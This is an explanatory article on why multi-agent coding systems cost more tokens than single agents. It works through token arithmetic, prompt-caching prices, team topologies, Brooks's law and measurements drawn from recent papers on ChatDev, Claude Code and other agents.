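# Communication overhead in multi-agent coding systems: cost and code quality

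## What is a multi-agent coding system, and what counts as communication overhead?

A multi-agent coding system consists of two or more AI agents that work on the same piece of software. Each agent runs a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, and keeps its own working record of the job. An agent has access to what the others have read or tried only when they share it in a message, document or file. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from a company that sells access to such models, defines these systems similarly, as several model instances with separate conversation contexts, coordinated through code. Communication overhead is the computation and time spent sharing information between agents.

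The idea of a multi-agent coding system grew out of the "virtual software company" systems of 2023, such as ChatDev and MetaGPT. These systems gave each agent a job title (product manager, programmer, tester) and had the agents work through a project in roughly the order a company would. Anthropic suggests a simpler design to newcomers, in which a lead agent (also called an orchestrator or planner) splits the task, hands the parts to workers (or subagents) and combines their results.

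### The agent loop

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones, and providers charge by the token. A model's context is everything it receives in one call, including instructions, the task, earlier messages and the contents of files. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of input and output tokens combined for one call.

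On its own, a model only produces text. To make a coding agent, engineers wrap it in a harness, software that supplies tools for searching a project, opening and editing files, and running commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model its instructions, a description of each tool, and the user's request, for instance to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model responds with a request to run a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the command request and the printed file to the prompt, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary message to the user instead of another tool request.

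Agents are expensive because they append to their history at every step. A model keeps no memory between calls, so each call has to contain everything in the previous one plus whatever is new. Suppose the first call holds 8,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. The tenth call then holds 17,000 tokens, and the ten calls together come to 125,000, although only 17,000 of those are not repeated from an earlier call. In general, *k* calls that start from *s* tokens and grow by *g* at each step read *ks* + *gk*(*k* − 1)/2 tokens, so in a long run the total rises with the square of the number of calls. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth in Codex. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in, a step called compaction, so even a single agent does not always carry its full history to the end.

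Prompt caching makes the repetition cheaper. When a call opens with exactly the same text as a recent one, the provider reuses the stored computation. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the company charges a tenth of the normal input price for the reused text on most of its models, and a twentieth or a fortieth on several of the newest, but adds a 25 percent surcharge when the text is first stored. By default, the stored copy expires after five minutes without use. Caching does not reduce the number of tokens the model processes.

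Many measurements of coding agents use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Each task gives an agent a real GitHub issue from one of 12 Python projects, and tests the agent never sees check whether its edit fixes the problem without breaking anything else. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explains that it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because many of the tests it audited reject correct solutions and models had seen some of the problems and answers in training.

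In *FlowPlan*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Sonnet 5 on 218 of this benchmark's tasks. A run used 803,000 tokens on average. Of those, 781,000 (97%) were cached history that the model read again, and about 3,500 were text that it wrote.

### One feature request, handled two ways

In an invented example, a small program prints a monthly sales report, and a user asks for a way to save the report as a CSV file, a plain-text table that spreadsheet programs can open.

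A single agent might need ten calls. It searches for the code that builds the report, opens the report file, opens the file that handles command-line options, edits each file in turn, writes a test and runs it. The test fails because the dates come out day-first. The agent corrects the code, runs the test again and tells the user that the option is ready. When the test fails, the agent's context already holds the request, both files, its edits and the test, so it can correct the code in one step. With the figures above, the agent reads 125,000 tokens over the whole run.

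Now suppose the request goes to a lead agent, a coder and a tester. The lead searches the project, opens the report file and sends the coder an assignment. The coder's context contains the assignment but not what the lead found, so the coder repeats the search, reopens the report file, opens the command-line file, makes the two edits and reports back. The lead gives the tester the requirements and a list of changed files, as the coder does for the checking agent in Anthropic's sample code. The tester opens both files, writes a test, runs it and reports the failure over the dates. The lead relays this to the coder, which corrects the code and reports back. The lead then asks the tester for another run, the tester runs the test and reports success, and the lead answers the user.

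That makes 22 calls: seven by the lead, eight by the coder and seven by the tester. If each agent also starts at 8,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 a call, the lead reads 77,000 tokens, the coder 92,000 and the tester 77,000, for a total of 246,000. Ten of the calls match the single agent's ten. Of the other twelve, eight sent an assignment or a report, and four searched for or opened something that a teammate had already looked at.

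The example puts the team at a disadvantage because the task is short and its steps depend on each other. The team would look better on a request that split into two large, separate halves, which could run at the same time.

### Five arrangements

A team's topology is the pattern of who may send information to whom. The most useful names for comparing teams come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compares one single-agent design with four kinds of team.

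| Arrangement | Who sends to whom | How the result comes together |
|---|---|---|
| Single | No one; there is one agent | The agent's own edits are the result |
| Independent | Each worker to a final collecting step, never to another worker | The collector joins the outputs without comparing them |
| Centralized | The lead to each worker, and each worker back to the lead | The lead checks and assembles the parts, often over several rounds |
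| Decentralized | Every agent to every other | The agents discuss in rounds until they reach a consensus |
| Hybrid | As in centralized, plus some direct links between workers | The lead assembles, after some exchange among the workers |

The CSV team above is centralized. In an independent version, three agents would each build the whole export without communicating, and their three sets of edits to the same two files would then have to be combined. In a decentralized version, the tester could ask the coder about the dates without going through the lead, but the team would have more communication channels. If every agent can message every other, three agents have three channels and ten agents have 45, whereas a lead with ten workers has ten.

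Kim and colleagues chose the four team designs so that each isolates some mechanism. For example, the independent team shows what parallel effort achieves without communication, and the centralized team adds a lead that can catch mistakes. The scheme describes only how information flows, so two centralized teams can still differ a good deal in their agents' roles, models and memory design.

### What passes between agents

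Agents exchange information in four main forms, and the costs differ.

Chat messages are the most direct form of communication overhead. The sender uses tokens to write a message, which then stays in the recipient's context. If a 500-token message arrives before the third of a worker's eight model calls, the worker reads it six times, which adds 3,000 input tokens.

A document, such as a plan or a description of how two parts of a program will connect, gives every reader the same text. The writer produces it once, which suits a decision that several workers depend on, but it goes out of date when the code departs from it and no one revises it.

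Shared files, chiefly the code itself, take up no space in a teammate's context until it opens them. But teammates are not notified when a file changes. If the coder edits a file that the tester has already opened, the tester has only the old version in its context until it opens the file again.

When a worker finishes, it returns a heavily compressed final report to the lead. In a customer support illustration from Anthropic, a worker goes through more than 2,000 tokens of order history and returns the 50 to 100 tokens that the main agent needs. This works well when the worker can tell in advance what will matter, but in coding it often can't. The coder in the example had no reason to mention its date format until a test failed over it. A single agent keeps one continuous record and doesn't have to make that selection, at least until compaction, while a team has to condense what it knows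 into messages. Kim and colleagues call the resulting loss and extra work a "coordination tax".

### Four kinds of cost

Discussions of overhead tend to run several costs together, and remedies for one may do nothing for another.

The first kind of communication overhead is the tokens that agents use to write messages, read them and keep them in context. Sending fewer or shorter messages reduces it.

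Another form of overhead is context that an agent must receive even though a teammate already had it. Every new agent needs instructions, tool descriptions and some knowledge of the code before it can start work, even if the agents never exchange messages. Caching helps less here than in a single agent's loop. It requires text that is identical from the beginning of the prompt, so a coder and a tester with different instructions cannot reuse each other's cached text. Agents launched at the same time with the same instructions also miss the cache, because Anthropic makes a cached copy available only after the first response has begun.

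Duplicated work occurs when two agents carry out the same step, or one carries out a step that nobody needed. Kim and colleagues give an example from a Minecraft benchmark in which the task is to craft an item. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary. Duplicated work is not always easy to distinguish from repeated context, but opening a file twice is a consequence of having two agents, whereas writing the same function twice happens because someone divided the task badly.

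The last source of overhead is combining the results. The lead has to read the reports, settle disagreements and fit the pieces into one working program. Two sets of edits may change the same lines, which creates a merge conflict that version-control software cannot resolve by itself. Even if the edits merge cleanly, the program may fail when it runs.

The first two costs, messages and re-supplied context, make up communication overhead. Coordination overhead is the wider term and takes in all four.

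### Measuring the overhead

The usual measure compares the team's token use with that of a single agent on the same task:

O = (team tokens − single-agent tokens) / single-agent tokens

For the CSV request, O = (246,000 − 125,000) / 125,000, or about 97 percent. A value of zero means the team used as many tokens as the single agent. The value can fall below zero because rereading several short histories can take fewer tokens than rereading one very long one. Anthropic reports that in its own tests, teams typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as single agents on equivalent tasks, which is an overhead of 200 to 900 percent. It does not describe the tasks or state the number of runs.

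Cost may not rise in proportion to token use. Suppose the three agents' instructions differ from the first line, rereading stored text costs a tenth of the normal price, and new text costs a quarter more than normal. The team's input then costs about 131 percent more than the single agent's, although it contains only 97 percent more tokens, because the team stores three separate openings and pays the higher rate for new text.

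Kim and colleagues use a formula of the same form and report overheads from 58 percent for independent teams to 515 percent for hybrid ones. They describe these figures as token budgets, but the percentages follow from their counts of reasoning turns, meaning rounds of model output and response. A centralized team averaged 27.7 turns and a single agent 7.2, which gives the reported 285 percent. The figures therefore measure how many more turns a team takes than a single agent, and readers can't convert them directly into a dollar cost.

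A comparison also needs repeated runs, because a single agent's cost varies between attempts at the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), single agents attempted each SWE-bench Verified task four times with each of eight models, and the most expensive attempt cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest. Comparing those two attempts would give an overhead of about 100 percent, even though no team was involved.

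## Why does the token bill grow when agents are added?

Software projects had a similar problem long before language models. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks, who had run the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued that people and months are not interchangeable on a software project. Twice as many reapers can cut a field of wheat in about half the time because they don't need to talk to each other, but adding programmers creates extra work in training and communication. Training grows in proportion to the team, since every newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan. If each part of the job also needs separate coordination with every other part, that effort grows with the number of pairs of people, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for a team of *n*.

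Brooks gives the example of a job planned for three people over four months that reaches its first milestone a month late. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. The training uses three person-months that were not in the plan, and redividing the work into five parts wastes some of what the team had finished. The product is as late as it would have been with no new staff. Brooks called his general rule an outrageous oversimplification: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

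### What carries over to agents

Agents share the features that Brooks's argument depends on. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares a team of agents to a distributed system, a group of computers that do one job by sending each other messages. In both, each member sees only part of the job, and what it sees can become out of date.

The main difference between people and agents is that a person can remember something after hearing it once, while an agent rereads its whole history at every call. Onboarding is also faster for agents, because a harness can copy the project's instructions into a new agent's context in seconds, without an experienced colleague stopping work to teach it. But the agent then rereads those instructions at every later call.

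Brooks also assumed that a project's cost is the number of people times the number of months, since a programmer's salary is the same in the first month as in the eighth. An agent's fortieth call, however, takes more tokens than its first because the agent has a longer history to reread. Dividing a job among several agents gives each a shorter history, a benefit with no counterpart in Brooks's book.

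### What one agent reads

The previous section's formula for one agent's input has two parts, which respond differently to extra agents. With an opening of *P* tokens and *g* new tokens a step, *k* calls read *kP* tokens of opening, plus a history that adds up to *g* times 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*k* − 1):

input tokens = *kP* + *gk*(*k* − 1)/2

If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens, adds 1,000 at each step and rereads everything before it at every step, it reads 1,180,000 tokens over 40 steps. The opening accounts for 400,000 of these and the accumulated history for 780,000. A 20-step run reads 390,000 tokens, about a third as many.

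On one issue that Sepidband and colleagues traced, Claude Code made 50 calls and used 2.70 million tokens. With their planning method added, it fixed the same issue in 17 calls and 0.53 million tokens, about a third of the calls and a fifth of the tokens.

A harness can also stop the growth by holding the context to a fixed size. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares a conversation that adds 500 tokens a turn with one whose context is held at 4,000 tokens. The growing conversation uses about six times as many input tokens over 100 turns and 13 times as many over 200.

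### Four agents on the same job

Suppose four agents divide the 40 steps evenly and never communicate. Each takes ten steps and reads 100,000 tokens of openings and 45,000 of history. Together they read 580,000 tokens, less than half of the single agent's 1,180,000. The openings still total 400,000 tokens because the team makes the same 40 calls. The entire reduction comes from the history, which falls from 780,000 tokens to 180,000.

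*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to estimate caching in a run by many agents. If *N* agents each take *T* turns of *m* tokens, they take in *NmT*(*T* + 1)/2 tokens in total. Input grows in proportion to the number of agents but roughly with the square of the number of turns each one takes, so many short runs use fewer input tokens than one long run with the same total number of turns.

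A single agent can get most of this saving by clearing its history after every ten steps and continuing from 1,500 tokens of notes. It then reads 625,000 tokens.

The even split is also a best case, because it assumes that the job divides into four independent parts and that the team takes no more steps than one agent would. If the four silent agents need 17 steps each instead of ten, together they read 1,224,000 tokens, and the advantage disappears.

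Mieczkowski and colleagues tested how much time such splits save. They gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 small programming subtasks, assigned the subtasks in advance, and varied how many depended on each other. They compared the speedups with Amdahl's law, which gives the maximum speedup for a given share of work that can run at the same time. With four agents, the maximum is about 3.1 times when that share is 90 percent and 1.6 times when it is 50 percent. Teams sped up the most when 18 of the 20 subtasks were independent, though on average they still fell short of the maximum. They sped up very little when 16 of the subtasks depended on each other, so on a job like that the user pays for extra agents and waits about as long.

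Suppose each of the four agents also sends a 500-token message to the other three at every step, a deliberately high volume. Each agent's history then grows by 3,000 tokens a step: 1,000 from its own work, 500 from its own message, and 1,500 from its teammates' messages. Each agent reads 100,000 + 3,000 × 45 = 235,000 tokens, and the team reads 940,000. That is 62 percent more than without messages, but still 20 percent less than the single agent reads.

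Most coding jobs also have some code that every agent needs, such as the definitions of shared data. If each agent carries 15,000 tokens of it from the first step, its opening grows to 25,000 tokens and the team's total rises to 1,540,000. The team now reads 31 percent more than the single agent, and the shared code accounts for 600,000 tokens of the total, while the messages account for 360,000. The single agent needs the same code, but it reads the files as it goes, within its 1,000 tokens a step.

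When the total is held at 40 steps, message tokens do not grow quadratically with team size, as Brooks's count of pairs does. A larger team delivers each message to more readers, but each reader has fewer steps left in which to reread it, and the two effects nearly cancel. Messages account for 380,000 tokens in a team of two, 360,000 in a team of four and 300,000 in a team of ten. Message tokens do grow quadratically when each new agent adds steps. If every agent takes ten steps, going from four agents to eight quadruples the message tokens, from 360,000 to 1,440,000. Real teams are probably closer to this second case, since Kim and colleagues found that a team's turns grow as a power law, faster than its headcount.

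### Sending the messages through a lead

Routing all messages through a lead agent does not reduce the total in this example. Suppose the four workers each send the lead a 500-token message at every step, and the lead returns one 500-token digest to all of them. Each worker's history now grows by 2,000 tokens a step, so the four workers together read 760,000 tokens. The lead takes in 2,000 tokens of messages and writes 500 at each of its own ten steps, so it reads 212,500. The total is 972,500 tokens, slightly more than when the workers all wrote to one another.

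A lead reduces the number of tokens the team reads only when there are at least five workers. With ten workers taking ten steps each, the team reads about 2.25 million tokens with a lead, compared with 3.7 million when all ten write to each other. That saving depends on the lead's digest being short. If the lead forwarded every message in full, there would be fewer channels, but the workers would read just as much as before, and the lead's own reading would add to the total.

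Communicating less often reduces the total further. If the lead sends each worker a 500-token assignment at the start and gets back a 500-token report at the end, the workers read 600,000 tokens and the lead, with two calls, reads 24,000, for a total of 624,000. Even if the lead first takes ten steps to study the code, the total is only 768,000. Keeping the 15,000 tokens of shared code in the workers' contexts would still add 600,000 tokens to their reading, because no change in routing removes it.

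### The same runs at current prices

Providers charge different prices for cached and uncached input, a difference the counts so far have ignored. *Context Has a Price* (2026) writes the cost of a run as *U* + *cC* + *pO*, where *U* is uncached input, *C* is cached input, *O* is output, and *c* and *p* are the prices of a cached token and an output token relative to an uncached input token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's prices as $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, so *c* is 0.025 and *p* is 5. The 25 percent storage surcharge, also listed in Anthropic's *Pricing*, raises the price of new text to $10 per million tokens.

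The table shows what each example costs at these prices, assuming that the agents cannot reuse each other's stored text. It leaves out the output tokens of the work itself, which would be about the same in every row.

| Arrangement | Input tokens read | Of these, new to the cache | Input cost | Input plus writing the messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 40 steps | 1,180,000 | 49,000 | $0.72 | $0.72 |
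| Four agents, silent | 580,000 | 76,000 | $0.86 | $0.86 |
| Four agents, messages to all at every step | 940,000 | 148,000 | $1.64 | $2.44 |
| The same, with 15,000 tokens of shared code each | 1,540,000 | 208,000 | $2.35 | $3.15 |
| Four workers and a lead, messages at every step | 972,500 | 144,500 | $1.61 | $2.61 |
| Four workers and a lead, one assignment and one report each | 624,000 | 92,000 | $1.03 | $1.19 |

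The single agent reads more tokens than every team except the one with shared code, yet it costs the least. If every input token were billed at $8 per million, the single agent would have cost $9.44 and the silent team $4.64. Caching reverses the order because a new token costs as much as 50 cached ones, and the team has more new tokens. Each agent on the team stores its own copy of the opening, at ten cents a copy, while the rereading that the team avoids would have cost little because those tokens are cached. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* shows algebraically that caching shrinks the part of the cost that grows with the square of a run's length and enlarges the part that grows in proportion to the length.

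It also changes what makes a message expensive. A 500-token message to three teammates costs two cents to write and another two cents to store in the four contexts that now hold it. Later rereading accounts for most of the message's token count but costs at most a third of a cent in total. The storage cost grows with each added reader.

The costs depend heavily on the assumption about reuse. If the four silent agents have identical openings and the harness starts one slightly before the others, the team stores the opening once and pays $0.57, less than the single agent costs. Placing the shared code in a common opening would lower the cost of the most expensive row from $3.15 to $2.41.

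OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same input and output prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, but a lower price of $0.40 per million tokens for cached input. At that rate the single agent costs $0.94 and the silent team $0.96, and the six rows stay in the same order. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, also measured higher costs with more agents. Runs in which Codex could delegate to subagents cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as single-agent runs, with cached input counted at its lower price.

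A team can also lose its cached input while the lead waits for its workers. If a lead with 100,000 tokens of history sits idle for more than five minutes, Anthropic's cached copy expires, and the lead's next call costs a dollar to store the history again instead of two cents to read it from the cache. That dollar is more than the single agent's whole run in the table. Anthropic sells a one-hour cache for twice the input price. OpenAI's storage price of $10 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra already covers 30 minutes, so a waiting lead is less of a problem there.

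Editing earlier text has a similar effect. *Context Has a Price* notes that changing an early part of the prompt invalidates the cache from that point on. If a harness keeps a live status note near the top of every agent's prompt, each progress report from a teammate would mean paying again for everything below the note. Adding updates at the end avoids this, but the old notes stay in the prompt.

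Using cheaper models for the workers only partly avoids the problem. According to *TurnCost* (2026), a cheap model has to beat the strong model's cached price, not its list price. GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra, but storing context for a new Sol worker costs $2.50 per million tokens, while an Astra lead could reread the same context for $0.40 per million. Any saving therefore has to come from the text the worker writes and the new files it opens.

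### Is eight the right number of agents?

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for the best team size by having agents build eight web applications, ranging from a birthday reminder to an online shop. They tested ten team sizes from 1 to 32 agents, using a workflow with four fixed roles (product manager, system architect, full-stack engineer and project manager). They kept the task descriptions, role prompts and model, a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2, the same throughout.

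Wu and colleagues divided each team's total tokens by its number of agents. On every application, tokens per agent first fell as the team grew, then rose. The minimum was at eight agents for five of the applications and at six for the ticket system. For the birthday reminder and a volunteer-registration system, they give 7.9 and 8.2, which must come from the smoothed curves since no team had a fractional size. Repeating the tasks in three web frameworks moved the minimum only slightly, such as to 6.9 for the ticket system. They interpret the curve as three regimes: one in which extra agents add useful parallel work, an efficient one around eight agents, and one in which coordination costs dominate.

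The bill depends on total tokens, which kept rising with team size on every application, so the smallest team was the cheapest. Tokens per agent falls almost automatically as a team grows, because any job uses some tokens once regardless of team size, and spreading them over more agents lowers the average even if the added agents contribute nothing. In the worked example, the team that uses the most tokens reads 31 percent more than the single agent, but it looks three times as efficient because it reads only 385,000 tokens per agent against 1,180,000.

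The average number of tokens per agent falls when a new agent adds fewer tokens than the current average, and rises when it adds more. The low point at about eight agents therefore means that each agent added beyond it in this workflow added more tokens than the average agent before it, so total use grew faster than the team. That fits Brooks's expectation, and about eight agents could be a sensible upper limit for someone who wants speed and will pay for it. But choosing a size on that basis also requires knowing how long each team took and how well its application worked, and Wu and colleagues don't report either by team size.

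### The Surgical Team Model

The second half of the paper proposes a remedy, the Surgical Team Model. The name comes from Brooks, who adopted Harlan Mills's proposal to organize programmers like a surgical team. One chief programmer, the surgeon, designs and writes all the code. A copilot knows all the code and discusses ideas with the surgeon, and eight others support them, including a tester, a toolsmith and a clerk who keeps the records. Ten people work on the problem, but only one or two of them determine the design. A project with 200 people organized this way would need to coordinate only 20 surgeons.

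Wu and colleagues use a central coordinator that splits the task, assigns the parts to specialists in areas like architecture, implementation and testing, passes on intermediate results, and assembles the output. Specialists contact each other directly only where one part depends on another, so the number of communication channels grows in proportion to the number of agents rather than its square.

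The Surgical Team Model borrows Brooks's communication pattern but drops much of the idea behind it. Brooks credited the surgical team's unity partly to the "lack of division of the problem", but the Surgical Team Model divides the problem among specialists. A single coding agent that writes everything, with helpers to run tests or look things up, would be closer to the original.

Wu and colleagues evaluated the Surgical Team Model by building five web applications with it, with the role-based system MetaGPT, and with Claude Code. They compared it with each of the other two separately, so it has two sets of results.

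| Average over five applications | MetaGPT | Surgical Team Model (first set) | Claude Code | Surgical Team Model (second set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions completed | 51% | 84% | 82.0% | 85.7% |
| Working lines of code | 143 | 386 | 764.8 | 696.8 |
| Model calls | 15 | 10 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Total tokens | 1,896 | 7,637 | 7,280 | 7,437 |
| Time in seconds | 23.5 | 136.0 | 159.7 | 214.5 |

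The Surgical Team Model completed far more of the required functions than MetaGPT with a third fewer calls, but it took almost six times as long and used four times as many tokens. Token use rose because each call produced more text. This extra generation alone may explain why it completed more functions, but the comparison doesn't include a MetaGPT run with an equal token budget to test this.

The results against Claude Code are close to a tie. The Surgical Team Model was 3.7 points ahead on completion, used 2 percent more tokens and took about a third longer. That lead is smaller than the variation in its own scores between the two sets. For example, it completed 78 percent of the equipment-borrowing system in one set and 100 percent in the other. One row of token counts looks like a misprint because it lists a total of 1,174 tokens for each system on an inventory program of some 900 to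 1,100 working lines. Leaving that row out raises both averages and keeps the 2 percent gap.

These were also very small runs. Claude Code averaged about 7,300 tokens per application here, while Sepidband and colleagues measured 3.7 million per issue for the same agent on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues, with 98 percent of those tokens read from the cache. The evaluation used moonshot-v1-8k, an older model than the one in the team-size experiment, with a context window of about 8,000 tokens, so no agent could build up the long history that makes rereading expensive. Wu and colleagues did not vary the size of the surgical team, and they caution that linear growth in channels is not evidence of linear growth in cost.

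## Where do the tokens go in measured runs?

The worked examples so far use invented step sizes. Salim, Latendresse and colleagues (2026) collected real token counts in *Tokenomics* by logging every model call that ChatDev, one of the virtual software companies of 2023, made while building 30 small programs, from a Fibonacci generator to a chess game. All the agents ran on the August 2025 version of GPT-5.

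The log records the input, output, and reasoning tokens for each call. Reasoning tokens are text the model generates before its answer. Salim and colleagues then sorted ChatDev's phases into six ordinary stages of software development. On average, code review used 59.4 percent of a run's tokens, while writing the first version of the code used 8.6 percent. They conclude that most tokens go to refining and checking code rather than to producing it the first time.

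The six stage averages add up to 127.6 percent because each average covers only the runs that included that stage, and ChatDev's agents skip stages they don't need. Code completion, which fills in files left unfinished, ran in 6 of the 30 tasks, and testing ran in 12. If the other four stages ran every time, weighting each average by the share of runs that included the stage brings the total to 100 percent.

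| Stage | Tasks in which it ran | Average share of tokens in those tasks | Share across all 30 tasks | Input as a share of the stage's tokens | Approximate share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 30 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 60.4% | 2% |
| Coding | 30 | 8.6% | 8.6% | 6.9% | 15% |
| Code completion | 6 | 26.8% | 5.4% | 47.7% | 6% |
| Code review | 30 | 59.4% | 59.4% | 51.4% | 62% |
| Testing | 12 | 10.3% | 4.1% | 60.8% | 4% |
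| Documentation | 30 | 20.1% | 20.1% | 80.2% | 11% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other figures. It uses GPT-5's list prices at the time, $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, counts reasoning as output, and ignores caching. Documentation accounts for a fifth of the tokens but about a ninth of the cost, because most of its tokens are input. First coding is mostly output, so its share of the cost is nearly double its share of the tokens. Review accounts for around 60 percent of both.

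Across a whole run, 53.9 percent of the tokens were input, 24.4 percent output and 21.6 percent reasoning. The model generates both the output and the reasoning, so the ratio of input to generated text is about 1.2 to 1. Salim and colleagues compare input with output alone, and take that ratio of roughly two to one as strong evidence that agents waste tokens by passing the same context back and forth. At the prices above, generated text makes up about 87 percent of the bill, so even removing every input token would have saved only about 13 percent.

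### What happens inside the review stage

Salim and colleagues call the review stage's share of tokens the "Cost of Conversation", because the programmer and the reviewer keep exchanging the full code. That share also includes work that any programmer would have to do. Nearly half of the review stage's tokens are output or reasoning. These make up about 29 percent of the tokens in a whole run, compared with 8 percent for the first coding stage, so the review stage generated between three and four times as much text. That text includes both comments on the code and revised code, and the counts don't separate the two.

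The token counts also don't show whether the revisions were worthwhile, since a review that catches a crash can use as many tokens as one that renames a variable. Salim and colleagues didn't report how well the programs worked before and after review.

They acknowledge several limits: one system, one model, 30 tasks, and very few runs behind the figures for code completion and testing. Their assignment of phases to stages is also one of several possible. For the question of overhead, the biggest gap is that no single agent built the same 30 programs, so there is no baseline for calculating how many of the tokens came from having a team.

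### The "communication tax"

Salim and colleagues call their input share a "communication tax", a term from *AgentTaxo* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). *AgentTaxo* uses it for duplicated tokens, which it identifies as a major reason why teams cost more than single agents. To find where the duplication arises, the paper sorts agents by function rather than job title into planners, reasoners and verifiers. In the CSV example, the lead is the planner, the coder is the reasoner and the tester is the verifier. The paper points in particular to reasoning results that agents use again for validation, as when the tester reads what the coder has just written.

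The survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes measurements on three teams with different structures: MetaGPT, which passes work from one agent to the next; CAMEL, whose agents are equals; and AgentVerse, which is hierarchical. The teams read two to three tokens for each one they wrote. The survey concludes that loading context costs more than generating text.

It is reasonable to call duplication a tax. The input share is a much looser measure of communication overhead because it combines three kinds of reading: text that is new to the whole team, text that a teammate already had, and an agent's own earlier history. Only the second is communication overhead. A single agent also spends a great deal of its input rereading its own history.

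### Single agents read even more

The SWE-bench Verified runs by Bai and colleagues are a good test because each used a single agent rather than a team. All of them used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with one of eight models, including GPT-5. According to the survey, these agents read more than 150 tokens for every token they wrote.

Other runs without a team give similar figures. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes programs to check whether an agent has completed its task. Its baseline, plain OpenCode (another open-source coding agent), used 104.5 million input tokens and 2.6 million output tokens on 58 tasks. Between 93 and 94 percent of the input came from the cache. Ward's *Your prompt is 3% of the tokens* (2026) includes the log of one thread in which Anthropic's Sonnet model planned a software change. The model read 9.9 million tokens and wrote 29,957.

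| Run | Agents | Input tokens per generated token | Input as a share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, Salim and colleagues | Team | 1.2 | 54% |
| MetaGPT, CAMEL and AgentVerse, Wang and colleagues | Teams | 2 to 3 | 67% to 75% |
| OpenCode, *Veritas* | Single | 40 | 98% |
| OpenHands, Bai and colleagues | Single | more than 150 | more than 99% |
| Claude Code, Sepidband and colleagues | Single | about 230 | more than 99% |
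| Planning thread, Ward | Single | about 330 | more than 99% |

The input share mostly reflects how long each agent runs and how much code it has to read, so it can't be used to detect communication overhead. By that measure, the single agents would have far more overhead than the teams. ChatDev wrote small programs from short descriptions and had little to read, whereas an agent on SWE-bench Verified searches a large existing project and rereads its findings dozens of times. The table therefore doesn't show that teams read less than single agents on the same job.

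The ratio of input to output tokens can even fall as agents communicate more. Suppose that agents in the 40-step job from the previous section write 300 tokens at each step, apart from any messages. The single agent reads 1,180,000 tokens and writes 12,000, a ratio of 98 to 1. Four silent agents read 580,000 and write the same 12,000, or 48 to 1. If they also send each other a 500-token message at every step, they read 940,000 tokens and write 32,000, or 29 to 1. The team that sends messages has the lowest ratio because its messages add to the output as well as the input and because its histories are short.

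### What a single agent spends its tokens on

Bai and colleagues divided the Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs into five phases. Exploring the code took 30 percent of the model calls, fixing it (including debugging and refining the edit) took 34 percent, and validation took 17 percent. Setup and closing steps made up the rest. So a single agent also used about half its calls for fixing and checking. This figure isn't directly comparable to ChatDev's 59.4 percent, because it measures calls rather than tokens and the tasks are repairs to existing programs. Still, it suggests that a large refinement share isn't unique to teams.

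Single agents also duplicate work. Bai and colleagues ranked the four attempts at each problem by cost and found that agents viewed and edited the same files again much more often in the expensive attempts. With the less economical models, such as Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder, about half of all file actions were repeats on a file the agent had already handled. Accuracy rose only slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next one and then leveled off.

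Token use also varied widely by model. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked much the same on the 230 tasks that all eight solved, so the ranking didn't come from some models attempting harder problems. If a comparison gave the team and the single agent different models, a gap this large could hide the team's overhead or be mistaken for it. The gap also means that the share of tokens ChatDev used at each stage with GPT-5 may not hold for another model.

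In every phase, reading cached history used the most tokens and cost the most money. Single calls, though, became expensive because of new material: a file the agent opened, the output of a test run, or a script it wrote. Ward's thread shows that the breakdown of tokens can be very different from the breakdown of dollars.

| | Tokens | Share of tokens | Ward's cost-weighted units | Share of units |
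|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input, not cached | 39,003 | 0.4% | 0.04 million | 2% |
| Input stored in the cache | 1,172,979 | 12% | 1.47 million | 61% |
| Input read from the cache | 8,697,896 | 88% | 0.87 million | 36% |
| Output | 29,957 | 0.3% | 0.03 million | 1% |

Storing text in the cache accounted for an eighth of the tokens and three fifths of the cost. Ward concludes that shortening the prompt affects only 3 percent of the spending, since the other 97 percent is cache traffic. Ward somewhat understates output by giving it the same weight as ordinary input. At five times the input price, output is about 6 percent of the spending and cache traffic about 93 percent. The conclusion still holds, and it applies to a thread working by itself.

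### How many times more than what?

A measured multiple on the same task would avoid these problems. Anthropic has published several multiples, but they have different baselines, and people often quote them without naming the baseline.

| Tokens used | Compared with | What Anthropic was measuring |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 times | A chat | Agents |
| About 15 times | A chat | Multi-agent systems |
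| 3 to 10 times | A single agent on an equivalent task | Multi-agent systems |
| About 7 times | A standard Claude Code session | Teams of Claude Code agents that plan before they edit |

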